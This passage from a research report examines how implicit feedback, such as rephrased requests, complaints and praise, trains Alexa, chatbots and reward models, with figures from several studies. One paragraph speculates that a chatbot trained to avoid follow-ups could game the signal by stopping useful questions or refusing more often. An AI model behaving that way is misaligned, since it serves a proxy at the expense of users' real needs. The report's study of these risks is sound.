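Amazon used this information to correct requests to Alexa without human labeling. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user whose request for the band Imagine Dragons was transcribed by speech recognition as "play maj and dragons". Some users in this position gave up or asked for pop music, while others spoke more clearly and got the band.

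The researchers took three months of logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions with no more than 45 seconds between requests. They replaced the wording of each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me", so that different phrasings of the same request counted as one. A session ended in failure if the user cut Alexa off or left after an error message, and in success otherwise.

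They then combined the sessions into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current one. For a troublesome request s, every possible replacement t gets a score:

Φ(t) = P(success | t) × Σₙ P⁽ⁿ⁾(t | s)

Here P(success | t) is the probability that a session ends successfully right after t, and P⁽ⁿ⁾(t | s) is the probability of getting from s to t in exactly n steps. Summing over n lets the model connect a first attempt to a fourth one. Alexa uses the replacement with the highest score if that score is higher than the success rate of s itself.

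Suppose that after saying "maj and dragons", 60% of users ask for Imagine Dragons, 20% ask for pop music and 20% give up. If requests for the band succeed 90% of the time and requests for pop music 95%, the two rewrites score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The original request never succeeds and "Imagine Dragons" has the higher score, so Alexa will treat the next "maj and dragons" as "Imagine Dragons" without asking the user.

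Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 such rewrites to be accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests reached only 55.2%, partly because its training data included each pair only once, however many users had made the same correction. In a live test of over two weeks, rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after launch, 11.8 rewrites significantly improved the result for every one that made it worse. Both live figures probably depend on Amazon's automatic detector of failed requests, not on users' ratings, but the ratio is close to the annotators' estimate of 12 to 1.

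The bad rewrites show that the method can't distinguish what people wanted from what they settled for. It changed a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter five" to "Carter four", apparently because the first had often failed and people had chosen something similar. It also changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs". After a failure, users try many different things but often end up making the same generic request, which nearly always works.

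Rewriting also changed the logs that later versions learned from. Once Alexa silently replaced "play theme" with Lorde's song "Team", "play theme" began to look like a successful request. The next version could then drop the rewrite, which would bring back the failures and start the cycle again. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) addressed this by comparing outcomes with and without each rewrite. They also gave less weight to a rewrite if the user's next request resembled it in spelling or sound, since that suggested the rewrite was wrong. In a live test of nearly six weeks in six languages, the new version had 23% to 31% fewer failures than the old one.

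Second attempts can also provide training labels. When a request failed and a rephrased version succeeded, *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) used Alexa's interpretation of the rephrased version as the label for the failed request. The researchers collected over eight million such pairs and trained a model on them to relabel other failed requests. Their detectors of dissatisfaction and rephrasing were imperfect, with F1 scores just above 0.70, but experts judged 399 of 1,000 new labels better than the old interpretation and only 77 worse. The retrained system's results differed from the old system's for fewer than 1% of requests. In a sample of 2,000 of those, the retrained system did better on 367 and worse on 196, and most of the others were ties.

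### Predicting satisfaction from the whole exchange

Rephrasing can also be one of many signals used to predict satisfaction. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on explicit feedback from a small sample of users whom Alexa asked, "Did I answer your question?" The model predicts a user's answer from the surrounding conversation, including any rephrasing or interruption, so it can also estimate the satisfaction of users whom Alexa didn't ask.

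Trained annotators agreed with 97.4% of users' yes-or-no answers, but most answers must have been "yes", which makes agreement by chance likely. The reported kappa of 0.79, which corrects for chance, implies that random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 88% of the time. Alexa also never asked users who interrupted it or told it to stop, who are especially likely to be dissatisfied.

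Park and colleagues combined two models, the first trained on users' answers and the second on annotators' judgments. Their system uses the user's own answer if there is one, then the first model's prediction if it is confident, and otherwise the second model's. Compared with the second model alone, the combination raised the share of dissatisfying responses detected from 47% to 60% and the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.69. However, the test labels came partly from users' answers, which favored the first model.

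In social conversation, users have no question for Alexa to answer. In *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019) built ConvSAT to predict user satisfaction with their Alexa Prize chatbot. Its inputs include the recent text, the user's sentiment, pauses before speaking, and how many words the user's latest message shares with the previous one.

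| ConvSAT's prediction | Compared with | Accuracy | Always guessing the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each turn | Annotators' labels | 79.3% | 57% |
| After the whole conversation | User's rating, split at 3.5 out of 5 | 73.1% | 59% |

The second test had only 93 conversations, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. Simple rules, such as counting four or more turns on a topic as satisfying, matched the annotators' labels 73.5% of the time. Removing all the behavioral measures, including word overlap, lowered ConvSAT's score by only about two points, perhaps because it could still detect repetition from the text.

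Neither study reports how well rephrasing alone predicts satisfaction, but Choi and colleagues give a reason to consider rephrasing in context. "I am done" probably signals dissatisfaction after several failures, but after a few enjoyable topics it may just mean the user has finished.

### What people do when a system misunderstands them

Many dissatisfied people never make a recognizable second attempt. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined Chinese e-commerce conversations in which the system had failed to understand the customer. About 64% of customers gave more information, 17% switched to a human agent and 10% quit. A rephrasing detector would therefore miss more than a quarter of them. These figures are based on experts' judgments of the conversations, not the customers' own accounts.

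Some of the 64% are also hard to detect. A user who asks "Where is my parcel?" may follow with "It's the blue one I ordered on Monday", which has no words in common with the first message. Other users repeat only the part that went wrong. *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at Apple that merges the repeated words into the original request.

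### When asking again isn't a complaint

People also give more information when nothing has gone wrong. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues (2023) distinguish rephrasing a failed request from refining a successful one. They found that Amazon's models often mistook refinements for rephrasings. In an invented example, a user asks what milk costs, gets a price, and then asks what organic milk costs. The model gave the first answer a 90% chance of being defective, although nothing was wrong with it.

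This confusion probably matters more for general chatbots. A user who asks for a song can usually stop once the right one plays, but a cover letter has many acceptable versions, and a good draft may give the user ideas for improving it. Typing also removes speech recognition errors, the most common cause of failure in the Yahoo Japan sample, so a smaller share of similar requests may be repairs.

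Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Write a short toast for my sister's wedding", and then sends one of these messages.

| Follow-up | Reason | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a brief toast for my sister's wedding" | The toast was two pages long | 5 |
| "Write a funny toast for my sister's wedding" | The toast was good, but the user would like to try a lighter one | 5 |
| "Write a short toast for my brother's wedding" | The user liked the toast and has another wedding to attend | 4 |

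Each follow-up changes one word out of eight, and all three are well within the limit that Sano and colleagues used for similar requests. The happiest user's follow-up is the closest match to the original request. A measure based on meaning might match "brief" with "short", but it would still be unreliable when someone sends the same request again to get a second version to choose from.

Checking the first toast's length would identify the complaint in this case. But Saito and colleagues found with GPT-5.1 that seeing the chatbot's response doesn't always help.

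Developers still use this signal in newer systems. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains personal agents partly on users' repeated requests. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding the causes of agents' failures, counts rephrasing, repetition and abrupt changes of topic as implicit signs of dissatisfaction. It multiplies the detector's confidence by 1 for explicit signals, 0.8 for strong implicit ones and 0.5 for weaker ones. It investigates a session if the highest result reaches 0.7, so a weaker implicit signal can't trigger an investigation by itself.

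A narrower rule could avoid some of the confusion. The one in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) lowers the reward when users repeat a preference they have already stated, correct the response or express dissatisfaction. Applied correctly, it would penalize the two-page toast but not the other two. It would miss users who quit and those who complain about something they hadn't thought to specify.

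None of these studies trained a chatbot to avoid every similar follow-up, so we can only infer what one would learn. It might write short, funny and sentimental toasts all at once so that the user has nothing left to request. It might also stop asking useful questions such as "How long should it be?", because the user's answer could repeat much of the original request. It could also refuse more often if users give up after being told that something is impossible, as they seem to have done with Yahoo Japan's assistant. A similar problem occurred with Alexa, when the system replaced the user's request with "shuffle my songs", a request that rarely failed.

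## Complaints, corrections and praise

Users sometimes say what they think of a response. Messages such as "That's wrong", "I asked for Sunday, not Saturday" and "Perfect, thanks" are easier to interpret than a long reply or a repeated request. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* calls such messages explicit feedback because their wording is explicit, while Liu and colleagues call them implicit. These messages are implicit signals by the definitions this report has used so far for ratings and behavior.

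### Asking what the chatbot should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a social chatbot that learned from satisfied and dissatisfied users in different ways. The chatbot first learned from conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. A separate model used the chatbot's last message and the user's reply to estimate how satisfied the user was. To train that model, crowdworkers talked to the chatbot and rated each of its messages from 1 to 5. The researchers counted 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

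When the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot carried on, and the researchers kept the user's message as an example of what to say in that situation. If the chatbot mentioned having two dogs and the user asked what breed they were, the chatbot learned to ask about breeds when someone else mentioned dogs. When the user seemed dissatisfied, the chatbot wrote, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later learned to predict the answer. About half of the answers (53%) would have worked as responses without editing. The rest were suggestions, instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", or lists of options.

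The researchers tested whether the chatbot could pick a person's real next message from 20 options. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Added to the training data | With 20,000 human examples | With 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 answers about what to say instead | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

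On average, 20,000 answers from dissatisfied users helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the chatbot had just made. A chatbot retrained halfway through collecting these answers ended up slightly more accurate (by 0.4 points) than one that collected them all at once.

When the researchers added the chatbot's own well-received messages to the examples it was trained to imitate, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Users' satisfaction with a message was therefore not enough to make it a good training example.

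The satisfaction model worked well, with an F1 score of 0.84 for finding dissatisfied users after training on only 1,000 examples. Hand-written patterns for common complaints were right 91% of the time when they flagged a message, but they found only 27% of the dissatisfied users. The researchers also tried flagging a message whenever the chatbot's uncertainty about its response was high, which ignores the user's reaction. The best F1 score from this method was 0.56, reached by flagging nearly everything.

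These results are much better than those of Saito and colleagues, whose best detectors of dissatisfaction with ChatGPT averaged about 33% precision, but the tasks were very different. About 38% of the test examples in the earlier study showed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.8% of the ChatGPT messages, and the researchers had removed the borderline cases. The 2019 chatbot also made cruder mistakes, which are easier to complain about.

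The experiment doesn't show that organic users would have enjoyed the improved chatbot more, because everyone who talked to it was a paid crowdworker and the test measured only how well it predicted human messages. It's also unclear whether imitating users would work outside small talk, since a recipe chatbot that copied its users would learn to ask for recipes rather than provide them. Users' answers about what the chatbot should have said don't have that problem, but collecting them means interrupting people who are already annoyed.

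### Predicting a complaint before it happens

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied people who had chosen to talk at home to their chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, which competed in the Alexa Prize in 2019 and 2020. They analyzed 393,841 exchanges in which a language model, GPT-2, had written the chatbot's message, and divided users' dissatisfaction into eight types.

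| Type | Example | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stop | "end the conversation please" | 3.68% |
| Doesn't understand the chatbot | "what do you mean" | 2.28% |
| Offensive | Obscene language or topics | 1.54% |
| Wants another topic | "change the subject" | 0.59% |
| Criticizes the chatbot | "you're so rude" | 0.56% |
| Feels misheard or ignored | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% |
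| Objects to a personal question | "none of your business" | 0.11% |
| Notices repetition | "you already said that" | 0.03% |
| Any of these | | 11.56% |

The types add up to less than the total because a separate classifier estimated each row. The classifiers combined hand-written patterns with a comparison to 3,240 hand-labeled messages. For example, if five of the seven most similar labeled messages expressed dissatisfaction, a new message got a score of 5/7, or 0.71.

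The most common type, a request to end the conversation, is also the least certain sign of dissatisfaction. People may ask a smart speaker to stop simply because they are finished.

Most bad responses drew no complaint. See and Manning checked 100 random exchanges for errors such as repetition, ignoring the user or making a strange assumption. They found errors in 53 of the chatbot's messages, but only 8 of the users who received those messages expressed dissatisfaction in their next message. Some instead patiently explained things to the chatbot, such as what cleaning a room involves. A developer who treated every message without a complaint as good would have mislabeled 45 of the 53 flawed messages.

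In 28% of complaints about repetition, the annotators found no error of any kind in the chatbot's preceding message, perhaps because the chatbot had repeated something from earlier in the conversation. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to criticize the chatbot or quit after its next error, and more likely to be offensive even when its next message was fine. A complaint can therefore be a delayed reaction to an earlier response.

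See and Manning then trained a model to predict dissatisfaction from the conversation and the chatbot's message, before the user replied. Its predictions correlated at 0.30 with the automatic labels. A version given only the earlier conversation reached 0.25, and one given only the chatbot's message reached 0.23. This confirms that such a model can get much of its accuracy from the earlier conversation alone. The full model's predictions were related to whether the user was already dissatisfied (0.26) but almost unrelated to whether the chatbot had made an error (0.02).

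The model was still somewhat useful for sample-and-rerank, where every candidate follows the same conversation. The researchers generated 20 candidates for each of 270 conversations in which the user had been clear and wasn't already dissatisfied. A member of their team then compared the candidate with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction to a random one, without knowing which was which.

| Preferred response | Share of conversations |
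|---|---|
| Lowest predicted dissatisfaction | 46.3% |
| Random candidate | 35.6% |
| Neither | 18.1% |

The lead of almost 11 points is similar to that of BlenderBot's best signals. The reported p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test, but a two-sided test gives about 0.06. The result also depends on one person's judgment. The model had learned, in part, which questions annoy people. "What happened?" and "What are you doing?" tended to draw complaints, while "Did you have fun?" drew few. The chatbot often repeated the unpopular questions when it hadn't understood an answer, so the model may have learned to avoid a symptom of the chatbot's confusion.

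### Five kinds of feedback

The complaints people type to ChatGPT-style assistants differ from those they speak to a smart speaker. The most widely used taxonomy for typed conversations comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. The examples below are invented and assume the user asked for Sunday trains from Leeds to York. The counts come from 223 multi-turn English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that one of the researchers read and labeled.

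| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "Leeds to York trains on Sunday" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Do any of those run before noon?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I meant Sunday, not Saturday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" | 9 |

The taxonomy treats everything except praise as negative. That is a harsh label for requests for clarification, which often mean that a response was on the right track but left something out. Praise is rare, presumably because thanking a chatbot, unlike correcting it, can't get the user a better answer.

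Human annotators agree fairly well on these labels. Two of the researchers on Liu and colleagues' study labeled the same set of about 54 conversations, with a kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the type of feedback. Language models did considerably worse at matching the human labels.

| Model | Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Find the passages containing feedback | 43% | 58% |
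| GPT-4o mini | Label short excerpts that end in feedback | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Label every follow-up in whole conversations | 61% | 36% |

The perfect precision on short excerpts means little, because the excerpts all end in feedback and so leave few chances for a false alarm. On whole conversations, which are the realistic test, GPT-4o mini missed almost two-thirds of the feedback.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini separate praise from complaints in the whole conversations. It found 58% of the negative feedback, but only 30% of the messages it labeled negative were actually negative. The 58% is hard to reconcile with the overall recall of 36%, because praise is rare and a model that finds 58% of complaints should therefore find more than 36% of all feedback. The two sets of results must come from different runs or different ways of counting. With either set of results, a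 developer would be training on many wrong labels.

Defining the categories in the prompt seems essential. Mixtral did far worse when the researchers asked it only to find passages that revealed how satisfied the user was. It returned 693 passages, many of them ordinary requests, and none matched the human labels.

A detector can also produce an accurate total from inaccurate labels. Mixtral found feedback in 34.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with more than one exchange, and human annotators also found it in 34.5% of the small sample, because Mixtral's false alarms and missed cases roughly canceled out. Such labels are fine for estimating how common feedback is, but a reward model trained on them would learn from both kinds of mistake.

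Newer models are probably better at this task. But even a model that agreed perfectly with annotators might disagree with users. In one of Saito and colleagues' Japanese conversations, ChatGPT said that a television drama had no scheduled repeats, and the user replied that no, they meant the one being broadcast now. Under the taxonomy, this is an error with a correction, but the user hadn't marked ChatGPT's response as dissatisfying. The user who asked for "5 more" uses for a brick was dissatisfied, though someone enjoying the list could have typed the same words.

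### Why estimates of frequency differ

Published estimates of how often users give feedback range from less than a fifth to more than four-fifths. The studies define feedback differently and divide by different totals.

| Source | Counts as feedback | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildReward* | Clear praise or criticism | Follow-ups | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | Another attempt at the same task, or praise | All user messages | 33% |
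| *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* | Any of the five kinds | Conversations | 35% |
| Liu and colleagues | Any of the five kinds | Follow-ups | 83% |

An invented conversation shows how far these choices can move the result. A user asks for a poem for a colleague who is retiring, then sends four follow-ups:

- "Make it funnier."
- "Can you mention that she keeps bees?"
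- "I said she's retiring, not dying!"
- "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?"

Only the complaint about dying is clear criticism, so by *WildReward*'s standard one of the four follow-ups (25%) contains feedback. Jin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues would probably also count the requests for humor and bees. The share would then be three of five user messages (60%) for Jin and colleagues and three of four follow-ups (75%) for Liu and colleagues. Counted by conversation, the share is 100%.

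*WildReward* used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, with instructions to accept only strong evidence. The model labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read a sample of the neutral messages and found that about 86% were new requests and 14% were related questions. They had also filtered out queries of fewer than five words. If that filter applied to follow-ups, it would have removed messages such as "That's wrong" and "Perfect, thanks".

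Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used the same collection but a much broader definition. They had GPT-4o sort the follow-ups into four types, then calculated each type's share of all user messages, including opening requests.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% | |
| New request | 40.4% | 55.4% |
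| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% | 36.4% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 1.7% |

Leaving out the opening requests widens the gap with *WildReward*, since 36.4% of follow-ups are then attempts with feedback, about twice *WildReward*'s share of negative messages. The definition must explain this part of the gap. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user who had received 20 themes for a summer camp asked for 20 more creative ones. In another, a user who had asked what wearing a hood means in an imaginary world then asked how its social classes see the custom. Both would probably count as neutral under *WildReward*'s instructions.

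GPT-4o's prompt also left out the chatbot's responses and contained only the opening request and the current one. Those two messages could show that a user was still working on the same task, but not whether anything had gone wrong. This may help explain why 83% of messages after the fifth turn counted as attempts with feedback, because people who are still writing after five turns have often spent the whole conversation on one project.

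The highest estimate also reflects which conversations Liu and colleagues chose. They labeled 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M that earlier annotators had already found to contain feedback. They chose 34 more from WildChat at random, but these were unusually long, with 29 reaching a fourth user message, while most WildChat conversations end after one exchange. Nearly half of the labeled WildChat follow-ups were the user's fifth message or later, and 85 of those 86 contained feedback.

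Even for these conversations, the 83% figure is uncertain. The published detection scores imply that 67% of messages contained feedback in one version of the test and about 25% in another.

*WildReward*'s estimate better indicates how many messages state a clear opinion, while the broader estimates are closer to how often people want something changed or added. None of them measures how often responses fail, since users didn't complain about most of Chirpy Cardinal's errors.

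### Turning reactions into a score

*WildReward* goes furthest in turning these messages into a reward model. It used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort follow-ups in English and Chinese conversations from WildChat into five levels. The examples again concern the Sunday trains.

| Level | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Sunday, not Saturday" | 2 |
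| Neutral or unclear | "What's the weather like in York?" | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Great! Is the early one direct?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thanks" | 4 |

Before dropping the neutral cases, the researchers relabeled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns in the same conversation. They assumed the user had been happy throughout, which held for 90% of the 20 cases they checked. This added about 12,310 positive examples. They also corrected 572 labels where users had complained about a justified refusal. The final dataset has about 186,000 examples.

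Positive labels are much more common in this dataset than praise is in the conversations. Clear criticism outnumbered clear praise by 17 to 1 in the original sample. But the relabeled messages increased the number of positive examples by 29%, which implies a total of about 55,000, or one for every 2.4 negative examples. Most of the increase must come from the broader category of positive engagement.

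Some of these labels may have trained the reward model on gpt-oss-120b's judgments rather than users' opinions. If a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the chatbot's response directly, marking good responses as positive engagement and bad ones as explicit rejection. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

Like BlenderBot's classifiers, the reward model never sees the follow-up. For each response it estimates three probabilities: that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimizes this loss, where I(y > k) is 1 if the true label is above k and 0 otherwise:

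L = −Σₖ [I(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3

The score adds the three probabilities to the lowest possible label:

R = 1 + Σₖ P(y > k)

Suppose the model's probabilities for a list of trains are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. This is the average label under these probabilities, which imply a 10% chance of a 1, 30% of a 2, 50% of a 3 and 10% of a 4.

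If the user's actual reaction was positive engagement, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.72. The loss rises to 1.13 if the reaction was an error correction and to 3.32 if it was an explicit rejection. Confusing neighboring levels therefore produces a smaller loss than confusing praise with rejection.

The loss uses only the order of the levels, but the score adds one point for each step up. Moving a response from rejection to correction therefore raises the score as much as moving it from engagement to satisfaction, although a developer might care much more about avoiding rejection.

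### How the reward model compares with conventional ones

The researchers trained versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight conventional reward models, which had mostly learned from large sets of preference pairs. The table shows the larger version's accuracy.

| Test | WildReward, 8B | Best conventional model | Conventional models that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
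| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% | 7 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% | 5 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% | 1 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% | None |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% | 4 of 8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% | None |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% | 3 of 8 |

*WildReward* describes these results as comparable or superior to those of conventional models, including some with 70 billion parameters. That is fair for the average across the seven tests, where the 8B version scores 73.1% and the two 70B models score 71.9% and 74.3%. But the 8B version does worse than almost every conventional model on RewardBench. It is also only average at predicting which of two responses people prefer, which is surprising for a model trained on people's reactions.

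The WildReward model's clearest advantage is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the factually better response when style and length are misleading. The 8B version lost 14 points between the easy and hard parts, while the eight conventional models lost between 17 and 47. One of the conventional 70B models fell from 92.2% to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Style and length therefore mislead the WildReward model less than they mislead these eight, but they still reduce its accuracy.

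The researchers suggest that their reward model learned its resistance to style from users, who complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, but they didn't train a conventional reward model from the same starting point for comparison. Theirs started from Qwen3, which is newer than the language models behind several conventional ones, and some of the resistance may have come from Qwen3. The labels based on gpt-oss-120b's own judgment could also have helped.

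The gap between the model's scores for two responses also helps predict whether it has ranked them correctly. After the researchers rescaled this gap into a probability, that probability differed from the model's actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, a conventional model. When they kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, about half the total, accuracy on the normal part of RM-Bench rose to 87%. A developer could use the model for pairs with a large gap and send the rest to people or a stronger model.

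The researchers also tested whether scores could be compared across conversations by measuring how often a response that drew a positive reaction outscored one that drew a negative reaction, even when the two came from different conversations. The WildReward models did much better than the conventional ones, but they had an advantage because the test used held-out WildChat conversations labeled in much the same way as their training data. The researchers had also removed complaints that they thought reflected only personal preference, so the test underrepresents complaints that a real product would face.

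Finally, they used the reward model to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO. For each of about 20,000 prompts, the chatbot generated eight responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair.

| Test | Before training | Trained with ArmoRM | Trained with WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena Hard | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average of six tests | 58.1 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

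The chatbot generated these responses during training. When the researchers instead generated four responses per prompt in advance, the average rose only to 58.6. The AlpacaEval score is adjusted for length, so the gain there probably isn't due only to a preference for longer answers. However, ArmoRM was a weak baseline, with the lowest scores of the eight conventional models on JudgeBench, PPE correctness and the normal part of RM-Bench. GPT-4o mini graded the responses on the two tests with the largest gains, and no users tried the trained chatbot.

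## Training on what the follow-up message says

When a chatbot suggests peppers that bake for forty minutes and the user replies, "I said twenty minutes", most training methods reduce the reply to a low score. The score discourages the whole recipe, including the parts that were fine, and doesn't record that the problem was the cooking time. A language model that reads the complaint can usually suggest something quicker, but the improvement is lost when the conversation ends, so the next person in a hurry may get the peppers again. Newer methods try to make the improvement permanent by training the model to give the answer it would have given after the complaint as its first response.

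An experiment with planted errors gives an idea of how much the content of a complaint helps a model correct its response. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took strong responses to difficult questions, mainly about software, mathematics and logic. They had the language model Gemini 3 Flash insert one error into each, such as the name of the wrong programming library. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty responses with different amounts of help. The table shows how often the revisions removed the error.

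| Feedback given to the model | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The response is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, being told only that the response was wrong helped about a third as much as being told how to fix it. A good-or-bad label would therefore have lost most of the feedback's benefit. But Gemini 3 Flash wrote these complaints as it inserted the errors, so they were always accurate. Real users' messages would probably help less. The experiment also involved no training.

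### Rewriting the response

Jin and colleagues use the follow-up to produce a better response, then train on the difference between it and the original. They start with follow-ups in which a user tries the same task again and adds feedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then revises its earlier response in light of the follow-up. The researchers instruct it not to make the response much longer unless the user asks, not to mention the feedback, and to keep to safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.

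The original and the rewrite then form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but an ordinary chat has only one, so the rewrite supplies the second. In the recipe example, the context is the request for a twenty-minute dinner, the worse response is the peppers and the better one might be an omelette. The complaint isn't part of the training example, so the model has to learn to suggest the omelette without it. The model does receive a short summary of the user's general preferences, called a persona, which a language model writes from the user's conversations.

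WildChat's users were reacting to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on OpenAI's outputs, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to go between them. A complaint in these pairs may therefore concern a fault that Llama's response doesn't have. If Llama had suggested a ten-minute salad, "I said twenty minutes" would make no sense as a reply. The researchers probably removed some of these cases when they filtered out rewrites that a reward model scored below the original.

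To test the result, Jin and colleagues took the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. At every turn, they used OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether the user would prefer a new response or ChatGPT's original one, based on a persona drawn from the user's earlier conversations. The table compares three versions of Llama on this test and two public ones, all scored from 0 to 100.

| Version of Llama | User-based test | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
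|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's message | 46.3 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites made with the user's message | 52.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 51.2 |

Training without the user's message gained 13.8 points on the user-based test, about 70% of the 19.5 points gained with it. Much of the benefit apparently came from having the model try again and keeping the attempts that a reward model scored highly.

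Even the remaining 5.7 points may not all come from the user's follow-up message. The model that didn't see the message didn't see its first response either, so it wrote from scratch while the other revised a draft. Revising might produce better responses whatever the user wrote. A fairer comparison would have the model revise its first response both with and without the message.

Length may also have contributed. On AlpacaEval, using the user's message added 7.5 points to the unadjusted score but only 0.5 to the length-adjusted score, which suggests that it made the trained model's responses longer. The user-based test has no such adjustment, and LLM judges often favor longer responses.

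The follow-up message seems to have helped more on users' opening requests, where its advantage was 9.8 points, than on later turns, where it was 4.0 points. One would expect this, because the model has to anticipate what users will want at first, and by later turns they have explained more. The message also helped the model tailor its responses. When both trained versions could see the user's persona during the test, the one trained with users' messages scored 7.9 points higher on how well its responses fitted the persona.

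A second method from the same study did almost as well without using users' reactions to the responses. Llama wrote 64 responses to each request, and an existing reward model, given the user's persona, selected the best and worst. The model trained on these pairs scored 51.3 on the user-based test and 77.9 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, where user-guided rewrites scored 35.2. Knowing a user's general preferences may therefore be nearly as useful as knowing what they thought of a particular response, and the method also works for requests that got no follow-up.

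Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. This supports the finding from the o3 evaluation that training helped. But the participants didn't compare rewrites made with and without the user's message, so their judgments don't show what the message added.

Jin and colleagues also tried the method on reasoning problems, where answers are right or wrong and no judge has to choose between styles. Training on rewritten solutions to math problems raised average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, including on science questions that weren't part of the training. But the users were simulated. Each pointed out the first faulty step in one of 10,000 flawed solutions, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Human annotators had located the errors by checking the solutions step by step,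 and few real users could find a mistake so reliably. The reasoning experiment also didn't include a model trained on rewrites made without the user's comment. In the user-based test, such rewrites accounted for most of the gain.

### Comparing the model with itself

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs no rewrite. Kleine Buening and colleagues add the user's follow-up to the original request, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it recalculates how likely it would have been to produce each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) of the response that the user has already seen. The change in the logarithm of that probability is the token's advantage:

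Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

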